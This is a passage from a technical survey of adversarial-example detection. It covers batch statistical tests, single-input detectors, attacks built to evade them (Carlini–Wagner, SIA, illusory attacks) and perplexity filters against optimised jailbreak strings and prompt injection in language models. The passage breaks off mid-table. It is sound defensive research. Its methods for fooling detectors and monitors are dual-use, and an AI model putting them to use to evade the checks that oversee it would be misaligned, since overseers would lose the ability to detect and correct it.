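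False alarms can also exceed the chosen rate, because the guarantee holds only if new clean data follow the same distribution as the reference set. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. At a nominal rate of 5%, USAD's spread statistic flagged 9.8% of clean batches from this collection, and its stability statistic flagged 7.8%. Raising the thresholds until only 1% of these batches set off an alarm still left the detection of PGD above 99.5%. That solves the problem for CIFAR-10.1, but a defender can't calibrate for a change in clean traffic before it happens.

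### A few adversarial inputs in much clean traffic

Most of these results come from batches in which every input is adversarial. The tests don't strictly require this, since even one adversarial source makes the null hypothesis false. But clean inputs dilute the signal quickly. If a share $\eta$ of the traffic is adversarial, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{clean}, \text{mixture}) = \eta^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{clean}, \text{adversarial})$$

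With one adversarial input in ten, only a hundredth of the squared MMD remains. Grosse and colleagues had already found that their test lost power as the share of clean inputs rose. *USAD* measured the loss on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and a reference set of 100 clean images. The figures show how often each test raised an alarm:

| Adversarial share | USAD, batch of 50 | USAD, batch of 200 | USAD, batch of 1,000 | SAMMD, batch of 1,000 |
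|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 1% | – | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

The tests raise an alarm on about 5% of clean batches, so SAMMD detected essentially nothing at any of these shares. USAD always detected a batch of ten adversarial images with no clean ones, even at half this budget, but it raised an alarm only 11.1% of the time when 20 adversarial images were mixed with 980 clean ones.

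The fixed reference set of 100 images limited the benefit of larger batches. The test's power depends on an effective sample size of $nm/(n+m)$, where $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the reference set and the batch. With 100 reference images, the effective sample size is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. With 1,000 reference images, it would be 500 for a batch of 1,000.

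More data can make up for a smaller share of adversarial inputs, but *USAD* derives that halving the share requires about four times the effective sample size for the same power. At a share of 10%, the test had 83.9% power with a batch of 100, which gave an effective sample size of 50. Matching that power at a share of 1% would take an effective sample size of about 5,000, or 10,000 clean images and 10,000 queries. By this rough extrapolation, about 100 adversarial inputs would reach the model before the test could run.

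Attackers can also lower the share of adversarial inputs in a batch by adding harmless queries or spreading the attack over a longer period. A defender could test each account's queries separately so that other users' clean traffic doesn't dilute the batch, but the attacker could then open more accounts and send only a few queries from each. An attacker who needs to get just one malicious file past a scanner may never send enough inputs to form a batch.

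## Checking inputs one at a time

A malware scanner has to accept or reject each file as it arrives, so it can't rely on a batch test. A single-input detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. If 5% of clean inputs cross the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 5%. The catch rate, the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, depends on the attack. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything catches every attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

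### Range checks and image statistics

The check that needs the least computation compares every value with the minimum and maximum that the format allows. It needs no tuning and raises no false alarms if valid inputs can never exceed those limits. It catches attacks that violate the box constraint, such as the unclipped few-pixel attack on VGG-16, but misses any attack that clips its values to the allowed range.

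Other checks look for unusual combinations of pixels. Principal component analysis ranks combinations of pixels by how much they vary across the training images, so the last components hardly vary at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging images that put unusual weight on these last components, and on MNIST this works against ordinary attacks. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits but slightly grey in adversarial ones. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. In effect, the detector was checking whether the border pixels stayed within their observed range. Using the same analysis on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images.

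Frequency checks use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. For one colour channel $X$ of an $N$ by $N$ image, the strength of the pattern with frequencies $l$ and $k$ is

$$|\mathcal{F}(X)(l,k)| = \left|\sum_{m,n=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i (lm+kn)/N}\, X(m,n)\right|$$

Attacks often leave strong traces at particular frequencies, even when the changes to the pixels look random. To detect them, the defender transforms each image into its frequency components and trains a simple classifier on their strengths, using both clean and attacked images. The classifier's decision boundary serves as the threshold. A more elaborate version applies the same transform to the outputs of the network's internal layers.

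### Density and stability inside the network

If a network labels a picture "cat", its internal representation of the picture should resemble those of the cats in the training data. Feinman and colleagues turned this idea into a density score:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the output of the last hidden layer, $X_t$ is the set of training images in the predicted class $t$, and $\sigma$ is a width. The score is the average similarity between the input and the images in that class, and the detector flags inputs whose score is too low. It caught Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, because the adversarial image scored higher than the original 80% of the time.

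Another kind of check adds randomness and measures how much the output changes. The noise can go into the image, as in *USAD*'s stability statistic, or into the network. Feinman and colleagues chose the network and used dropout, which switches off random parts of it. Running the randomised network $F_r$ on the same input $L$ times gives the uncertainty

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|_2^2$$

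$U$ is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. Suppose 29 of 30 runs give one label a probability of 1, and the other run gives a different label a probability of 1. Then $U = 1 - (29/30)^2 - (1/30)^2 \approx 0.064$, which is above the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST. At that threshold, the detector caught 96% of gradient-sign and JSMA examples with fewer than 1% false alarms. It also caught 75% of the examples from their own stronger attack on MNIST, and 95% on CIFAR-10.

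### Ten detectors against an attacker who knows them

Carlini and Wagner then attacked these and other detectors directly. Their 2017 study covered ten detectors, and for each one they looked for a loss function that penalises detection as well as the correct label. For the density detector, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\, 0)\big)$$

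The term $\ell$ pushes the image towards the false label. With the chosen $\epsilon$, the last term falls to zero once the image has a higher density than half of the training images.

All ten detectors failed. Five of them made the attacker's changes larger, at least on some images. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the change as a multiple of the size needed without a detector:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
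|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for adversarial inputs | 1.10 | Under 1.05 |
| Second network that examines the image | 1.13 | Under 1.05 |
| Second network that examines internal layers | – | 1.34 |
| Density of internal representations | 1.86 | Ordinary attack already escapes |
| Dropout uncertainty | 1.80 | About 5 |

On MNIST, evading the density and dropout detectors required changes large enough that people might begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the changes remained invisible even after a fivefold increase, because the original ones were so small. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and warned against judging a detector on MNIST alone.

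The other five added no protection. An attack that left the last principal components unchanged escaped the check on those components. A related defence gave the classifier only the first components, but its best version was still less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network. A detector that applied principal component analysis to internal layers flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Blurring the image before classification did nothing against an informed attacker, who could treat the blur as one more layer of the network. The MMD batch test failed to detect even the ordinary attack when given 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

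The attack's success depended heavily on the loss function. The dropout detector still caught 60% of the examples in the first attempt. The team then optimised each image against several fixed random settings of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the detector worked fairly well.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much either. The team trained its own copy of the dropout-protected network on different MNIST images and attacked the copy. About 90% of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the original, and making the changes a further 15% larger raised this to 98%.

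### The dispute over 8/255

*RobustBench* (2020) describes a public leaderboard that ranks CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that this setting is "unrealistically strong", because a simple frequency detector catches nearly every attack.

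They attacked an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and ran the Fourier check on the images, with a random forest as the classifier. They reported misses along with F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number. The last column below is calculated from those scores on the assumption that half of the test images were clean:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success with no detector | Missed by the detector | Implied false alarms |
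|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94% | 10% | 28% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56% | 26% | 38% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53% | 42% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 43% | 56% |

The detector was very good at catching AutoAttack at 8/255 but close to chance on the last two attacks. It flagged 57% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack and, on the same assumption, 56% of clean ones. Both attacks make the smallest changes they can, yet they fooled the network every time. An attacker would therefore have no reason to use AutoAttack at 8/255 against this network.

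Lorenz and colleagues also found that detection improved with resolution. On ImageNet images attacked at 8/255, the detector missed 11% at 32 by 32 pixels and under 1% at 128 by 128. Judging by the F1 scores, it also flagged about a third of clean images at both sizes. The version that examined internal layers did much better at the larger size, missing 0.3% of attacked images and flagging about 3% of clean ones.

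*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, cites this argument as one reason for measuring robustness mainly with simpler attacks.

The first of two replies is that Lorenz and colleagues attacked a network with no adversarial training, which a budget of 2/255 was almost enough to defeat. The leaderboard is meant to compare models that resist such small changes, so it needs a budget large enough to reveal differences between them.

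The stronger reply is that AutoAttack was not adapted to evade the detector. AutoAttack would never produce many of the images within 8/255 of an original. The detector catches AutoAttack's images because they have a recognisable pattern, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for images without that pattern. Even without a detector, a fixed suite of attacks can miss some that would succeed. *RobustBench* describes a model whose robust accuracy fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% when one of the four attacks ran with more random restarts. Lorenz and colleagues are right that AutoAttack at full budget is a poor model of an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but their results do not show that the detector would stop such an attacker.

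### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time does not matter, detecting an attack is easier than classifying the attacked image correctly by at most a factor of two in the size of the attack.

His theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original, the classifier works as follows:

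1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts.
3. Use the label of the accepted image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image, that image is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

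If the detector is robust at 8/255, an attacker may change each value in the new classifier's input by up to four levels, and the classifier then searches changes of up to four more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with up to nine options each, so the search could involve $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Nobody could run this classifier by brute force, but it is useful for judging claims about detectors because it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that the robustness of current classifiers seems to be limited more by data than by computing power.

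He applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. One paper claimed at least 75% robust accuracy for its detector on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at half that distance, 1.45. The best classifier known at that distance had 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any existing one, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

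The theorem does not prove that these claims are false, since a slow classifier might be that much better. But results from defences with mathematical guarantees, which weak attacks cannot inflate, support Tramèr's suspicion. One certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had a similar 39% at half that distance, 4/255, which almost exactly matches the theorem's factor of two. The proof requires a measure of distance in which two steps together never cover more than the sum of their lengths. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not have this property.

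### Detector tests in 2025 and 2026

Some recent evaluations still rely on fixed attacks. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses A²D, a detector that attacks each input again and measures how easily its label changes. On CIFAR-10, A²D caught about 94–95% of adversarial examples on average across four attacks, but wrongly flagged about 14% of clean images.

More papers now attack the detector as well as the classifier, including *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The paper counts an attack as successful only if it changes the label and escapes detection. At 5% false alarms, one component of the detector alone left a robust accuracy of 21–23%, and adding a second raised this to about 93%. By Tramèr's theorem, a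 figure that high also implies a very robust classifier at half the distance, so it needs confirmation from stronger attacks. The 93% also excludes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which Tramèr's measure would count as failures.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, give the clearest comparison, because they attacked each detector through its own score. Their detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it on images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. The score is

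$$A(x) = 1 - \pi_{\text{verifier}}\big(\hat{y}(x) \mid x\big)$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the classifier's label and $\pi_{\text{verifier}}$ is the probability that the verifier gives to that label. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images exceed it.

They compared the verifier with four older kinds of score. One is the classifier's confidence in its top label, and another, called energy, combines all its raw scores. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the internal representation lies from the training data, relative to the usual spread. The last is a simple classifier trained on internal activations. With a budget of 8/255, the catch rates at 5% false alarms were:

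| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Confidence | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Energy | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Activation classifier | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Mahalanobis result is striking because *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) had listed this detector among the "strong and popular" ones. AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC after the attack was 0.55%, meaning that adversarial images almost always looked more normal than clean ones. The team did not test the Fourier detector, but the results confirm that a budget of 8/255 is more than enough to evade several standard detection scores.

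The verifier still missed more than half of the attacks on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21.5% of them at a 1% false alarm rate, and only 2.7% of those from an ℓ2 attack at a 5% false alarm rate. Nearly all of its advantage came from training on attacks aimed at it. Without that training, it missed 99.8% of attacks. The verifier is therefore close to an adversarially trained classifier and is also weak against kinds of change that were not in its training.

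### Perplexity filters for text

Some attacks on language models add an optimised string to a prompt, and the string is often gibberish. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the filter computes

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

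A short run of improbable tokens may barely raise the perplexity of a long, ordinary text. If 90 tokens each have a probability of 1/10 and 10 tokens each have a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 20. A windowed filter splits the text into short pieces and flags the whole text if any piece is too improbable. A window containing only the 10 improbable tokens would have a perplexity of 10,000.

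In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the plain and windowed filters on five models with about 7 billion parameters each. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests without added strings, because the filters were meant to catch the optimised strings, not the requests themselves. The filters caught practically all of the attacked prompts. But on ordinary instructions, the plain filter raised false alarms 6.3% of the time on average and the windowed one 8.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16.2% between models. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject so many legitimate prompts, and suggested using an alarm to trigger other defences instead.

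Jain and colleagues also tested attacks designed to get past the filter. Unlike the image attacks, these lost much of their effect, because the optimisers of the time struggled to find text that was both probable and harmful. They left open whether better optimisers would change this.

Later tests show that the filter's success depends on the attack producing unreadable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it worked extremely well against such strings but poorly against readable attacks. Code, web addresses and mathematics may also set it off, since they are naturally improbable. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) concludes that perplexity varies too much between inputs for a filter to be practical on its own. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested the filter against attacks through retrieved documents and reported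 AUCs of 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197 on three document collections. The last figure means the adversarial documents usually looked more normal than the genuine ones, which were financial texts.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector with good rates gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with 5% false alarms. Out of a million inputs:

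| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| All inputs | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged inputs are adversarial, or about 1 in 527. With $p$ for the adversarial share of the traffic, $c$ for the catch rate and $a$ for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

$$P(\text{adversarial} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)a}$$

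When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial only to about 1 in 501, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to about 1 in 106. For half of the flagged inputs to be adversarial, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

A stricter threshold usually detects fewer adversarial examples. For the verifier on CIFAR-10, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are genuine from about 1 in 1,290 to 1 in 465, but it would also reduce the detection rate by almost half.

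The result also depends on how common attacks are, which a defender seldom knows. If 1 input in 100 were adversarial, about 1 in 6 of the original detector's alarms would be correct. A service under active attack could therefore act on alarms that it would have to ignore in normal traffic.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the defender handles flagged inputs. Rejecting 5% of legitimate files would make most scanners unusable, but a defender might be able to run a slower check on that 5%. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 2,500 clean inputs and 90 adversarial ones would remain flagged, so about 1 alarm in 29 would be an attack. Two detectors that use the same internal layer would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than this.

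## Attacks built to match clean-data statistics

In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner had to find a suitable loss function for each detector they attacked, whereas Kaya and colleagues designed a single attack to work against many detectors. Their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) alters a batch of images together so that a network's internal representations of them follow the same distribution as those of clean images. They present it as a general-purpose test, because the adaptive attacks that researchers design themselves are often too weak and make detectors look better than they are.

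### How the attack draws a batch towards clean images

The attacker starts with $m$ clean images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and chooses a false label $t_j$ for each. A separate set of clean images, the guide set $G$, shows what the altered batch should resemble. For one layer of the network, the attack looks for the changes that solve

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m} \; \gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(G,\{x_j+\delta_j\}\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta,\,x_j+\delta_j,\,t_j)$$

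The MMD term compares the layer's outputs on the altered batch with its outputs on the guide set. The misclassification term sums the model's loss on the false labels, so it falls as the model starts to predict those labels. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two terms, and setting it to zero leaves an ordinary targeted attack.

To lower the MMD, the altered images must resemble the guide images without resembling each other too much. Moving every image to the same typical point would not work, because real images vary. The best change to one image therefore depends on the rest of the batch.

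Kaya and colleagues choose guide images with the same mix of predicted labels as the attack's targets. If the attacker wants the network to label 30 images as horses, the guide set contains about 30 images that the network labels as horses. The detectors choose their clean comparison images the same way, so an unusual mix of labels does not by itself trigger detection. The attack averages the MMD over three guide sets to avoid copying the peculiarities of any one set.

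SIA uses PGD to minimise its objective in 200 steps, on batches of 250 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). Ordinary PGD needed a budget of only 0.02 to fool the same network nearly every time. Each SIA step took 30–40% longer than an ordinary PGD step, and altering 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 10 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for a 50-step PGD attack.

### Why the attack has to match every layer

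Matching clean-data statistics at the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 hid the adversarial batch at that layer but left it detectable at most earlier layers. Matching an early layer can also leave a batch detectable at later layers. When Kaya and colleagues matched the fifth layer, an MMD test at that layer flagged 3% of batches of 100 images, but the same test at the fourteenth layer flagged all of them.

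Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so if the adversarial and clean images had exactly the same distribution at the fifth layer, they would also have the same distribution at the fourteenth. The difference detected at the fourteenth layer must already have existed at the fifth, in a form that the test missed.

One possible reason is that the detectors average neighbouring values to shorten each layer's output. Suppose a layer produces the pair (0.5, 0.5) for a clean image and (0, 1) for an adversarial one. Both pairs average 0.5, so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish them. But a later layer that subtracts the first value from the second gets 0 for the clean image and 1 for the adversarial one.

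SIA therefore sums the MMD terms for all layers, weighting them equally. With a weight of 32, 97% of the altered images received their false label, and the tests flagged only 0–3% of batches of 100 at any layer.

An older method, the feature-level attack, alters each image so that its representation matches that of a single guide image. When Kaya and colleagues applied it to all layers, it succeeded 99% of the time, but the tests still flagged 78% of batches on average and 100% at the most sensitive layer. They attribute this to the fact that images can be close at one layer but not at another. For pairs of ship and horse pictures, the rank correlation between distances at the second and fifth layers was 0.77, but between the second and fourteenth it was 0.16.

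SIA matches whole batches, so an altered image can resemble different clean images at different layers. In one example, the attack made the network label a candle as a bow tie. The closest clean image was an orange at the seventh layer, a lampshade at the twelfth and a bow tie at the seventeenth.

### The trade-off between success and detection

Raising $\gamma$ makes the batch harder to detect but leaves more images with the wrong label for the attacker's purposes. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 300 images in each test, the results were:

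| Weight $\gamma$ | Attack success rate | Batches detected by SAMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

The detectors flagged fewer than 5% of clean batches, so the 6% detection rate at a weight of 32 is close to the false-alarm rate. Raising the weight to 128 makes the attack succeed less often, so an attacker would need about 167 images to get the 97 successes that 100 images give at a weight of 32.

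The attack also worked on other networks and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table shows detection rates with 300 images per test, and the layer column gives the highest rate at any single layer:

| Data | Network | Attack success | Most sensitive layer | SAMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 97% | 7% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 94% | 4% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 100% | 9% | 1% |
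| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 100% | 6% | 2% |

VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is the main exception. SAMMD detected none of the 100-image batches but 28% of the 300-image batches, so the attack had left a difference detectable with more images.

Because SIA minimises MMD, a test that uses another statistic might still detect it. Kaya and colleagues checked this with a classifier two-sample test at each layer, using 300 images to train the classifier and 300 to test it. The two-sample test flagged at most 6% of the ResNet-50 batches on CIFAR-10, about the same as the MMD tests.

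Adversarial training made SIA less successful and harder to hide, though SAMMD still missed more than half of the SIA batches. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, SIA and PGD each succeeded 42% of the time at a budget of 0.03. With 300 images, SAMMD detected 37% of the SIA batches and all of the PGD batches. Raising the budget to 0.07, about 18 levels out of 255, increased SIA's success rate to 82% and its detection rate to 46%.

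### Using the same attack on single-input detectors

Kaya and colleagues then gave the same SIA images to four detectors that score one image at a time: Feinman and colleagues' density score; I-Defender, which fits a statistical model to each class's representations; the "odds" test, which measures how an image's raw scores respond to noise; and JTLA, which compares an image with its nearest clean neighbours at several layers.

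The table gives the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of adversarial images. Random guessing has a false-alarm rate of 95%. The partial AUC measures detection at false-alarm rates below 20%, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | False alarms, PGD | False alarms, SIA | Partial AUC, PGD | Partial AUC, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 40% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
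| Odds | 56% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Kaya and colleagues describe these results as near chance. That is accurate for the density score, but the other three still carried some information about which images were adversarial. JTLA was already poor at detecting PGD, so SIA could not make it much worse.

An attack designed for one detector can evade it better than SIA does. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes an attack that imitates how a clean image's raw scores behave, and the odds test caught fewer than 2.2% of its examples in every setting. SIA is therefore useful as a first test, because a detector that fails against it is insecure, but a tailored attack may still defeat a detector that partly withstands SIA.

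SIA can also hide changes in data that are unrelated to misclassification. Kaya and colleagues dropped the misclassification term and used the MMD term to alter pictures of Boeing 747s so that their features inside a network matched those of Boeing 737s. A test for detecting changes in incoming data flagged every batch of 100 unaltered 747s but no altered batches, even with 300 images. The method also kept a similar test from detecting artificial snow on Tiny-ImageNet photographs.

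SIA also defeated ReAct, a detector for inputs unlike the training data. ReAct normally distinguished photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with a 19% false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. After SIA altered the photographs with a budget of only 0.01, the false-positive rate rose to 95%, which is no better than guessing.

### Larger batches and unfamiliar networks

SAMMD also needs images to tune its kernel, so a result "with 300 images" requires 600 in total. When Kaya and colleagues gave it 2,000 SIA examples, it detected 78% of batches with 4% false alarms. The best layer test, given 1,000 images, detected 27% with about 8% false alarms. Both methods had detected standard attacks every time with 50 test images.

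The attack adjusts 250 images at a time, which may explain why tests on much larger batches can detect it. Differences too small to measure in 250 images barely affect the optimisation, but they become measurable in 1,000. Kaya and colleagues doubt that a real defender would have this many adversarial examples, particularly since the test batches contained no clean images to dilute the signal.

SIA was also much easier to detect when the attacker did not have the target network. Kaya and colleagues made the examples on one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another. They adjusted PGD's budget to give similar success rates:

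| Made on | Tested on | SIA success | SIA detected, 50 images | SIA detected, 100 images | PGD detected, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | 46% | 19% | 84% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 24% | 21% | 89% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 41% | 41% | 94% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | 46% | 60% | 99% | 100% |

These are the rates at the most sensitive layer. Even when the two networks had the same design, detection with 100 images rose from 3% on the original network to 84% on the other. An attack that matches one network's representations evidently does not match another's, although SIA was still harder to detect than PGD in small batches.

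### Indistinguishable to which test?

A claim of indistinguishability must specify the network and layer that supply the representations, the test, and the sample size. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, defines indistinguishability relative to a test it calls a distinguisher, a function meant to output 0 for benign inputs and 1 for adversarial ones. It treats perfect indistinguishability as an ideal and uses a looser notion of stealth in practice.

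A detector that checks several statistics together can still miss an obvious difference. *How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) gives the example of two sets of points in a plane, one filling a disc and the other forming a ring. With the right inner radius and scaling, both sets have the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments, which are averages of products of four coordinates. A detector that uses only those quantities cannot tell the sets apart, even with unlimited data.

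Kaleche also proves a lower limit on the complexity of moment tests, which compare averages of polynomials in the data. To be sure of detecting a feature of size $s$ that contains a share $f$ of the data, the polynomial's degree $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/f)}{2s}$$

For data scaled to between −1 and 1, a polynomial test needs a degree of at least 24 to detect a feature of size 0.1 that contains 1% of the points. Halving the feature's size raises the minimum degree to 47. This limit does not apply to Gaussian-kernel MMD, which is not a polynomial test, but its kernel width still has to suit the feature. In 26 measurements, the best width was typically close to the feature's size, with a median ratio of 1.12.

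Kaleche then optimised an attack against four statistics: the mean, the covariance, the distance to nearby points and a fourth-order moment. The attack evaded all four, but an MMD test with a suitable kernel width still detected it. But Kaleche had not optimised the attack against the MMD test, and Kaya and colleagues show that an attacker can evade that test too. An extra test may therefore help only until attackers learn of it.

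Extra tests can also be redundant. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies organisations that manipulate the data they give to a fairness auditor. The manipulated samples had to pass seven statistical tests, two of which used MMD. Removing the two MMD tests barely changed how fair an undetected sample could look.

### Illusory attacks on sequences of observations

Some systems act over many steps, such as a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. An attacker can change each sensor reading only slightly and still produce an impossible sequence, such as one in which the pole jumps from one angle to another. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits how much an attack can change the distribution of whole sequences.

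Let $\rho$ be the distribution of sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attack $\nu$. An illusory attack minimises the victim's expected reward subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete sequence, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An attack is "perfect" if it changes what the victim sees while keeping the divergence at zero.

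Unlike SIA's objective, this limit applies to every possible test on the sequences. If a test has false-alarm rate $a$ and catch rate $c$, then

$$a\ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c} \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)$$

Suppose the divergence is 0.01. At a 5% false-alarm rate, no test on a single sequence can detect more than about 8.7% of attacks. But divergences add up over independent sequences, so with 100 of them the total is 1 and the limit rises to about 71%.

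Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the perfect version with a one-step task. The system starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time, and the victim must choose the right action for the state it sees. An unrestricted attacker always shows the victim the other state, which reduces the victim's average reward from 1 to 0. But the victim now sees A two-thirds of the time, which reveals the attack over repeated trials.

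A perfect attacker always reports A as B but reports B as A only half the time. The victim then sees A with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, exactly as before. The victim's average reward is 1/6, so the attacker gives up a sixth of the possible damage to stay perfectly concealed.

For longer tasks, the team compared illusory attacks with SA-MDP, a standard learned attack that limits only the size of each change. Both had the same size limit of 0.2. The detector learned from sequences without attacks, and the team set its threshold for 3% false alarms. CartPole and Pendulum are balancing tasks, while HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running robots:

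| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, SA-MDP | SA-MDP detected | Reward, illusory | Illusory detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3 | 100% | 11.0 | 3.7% |
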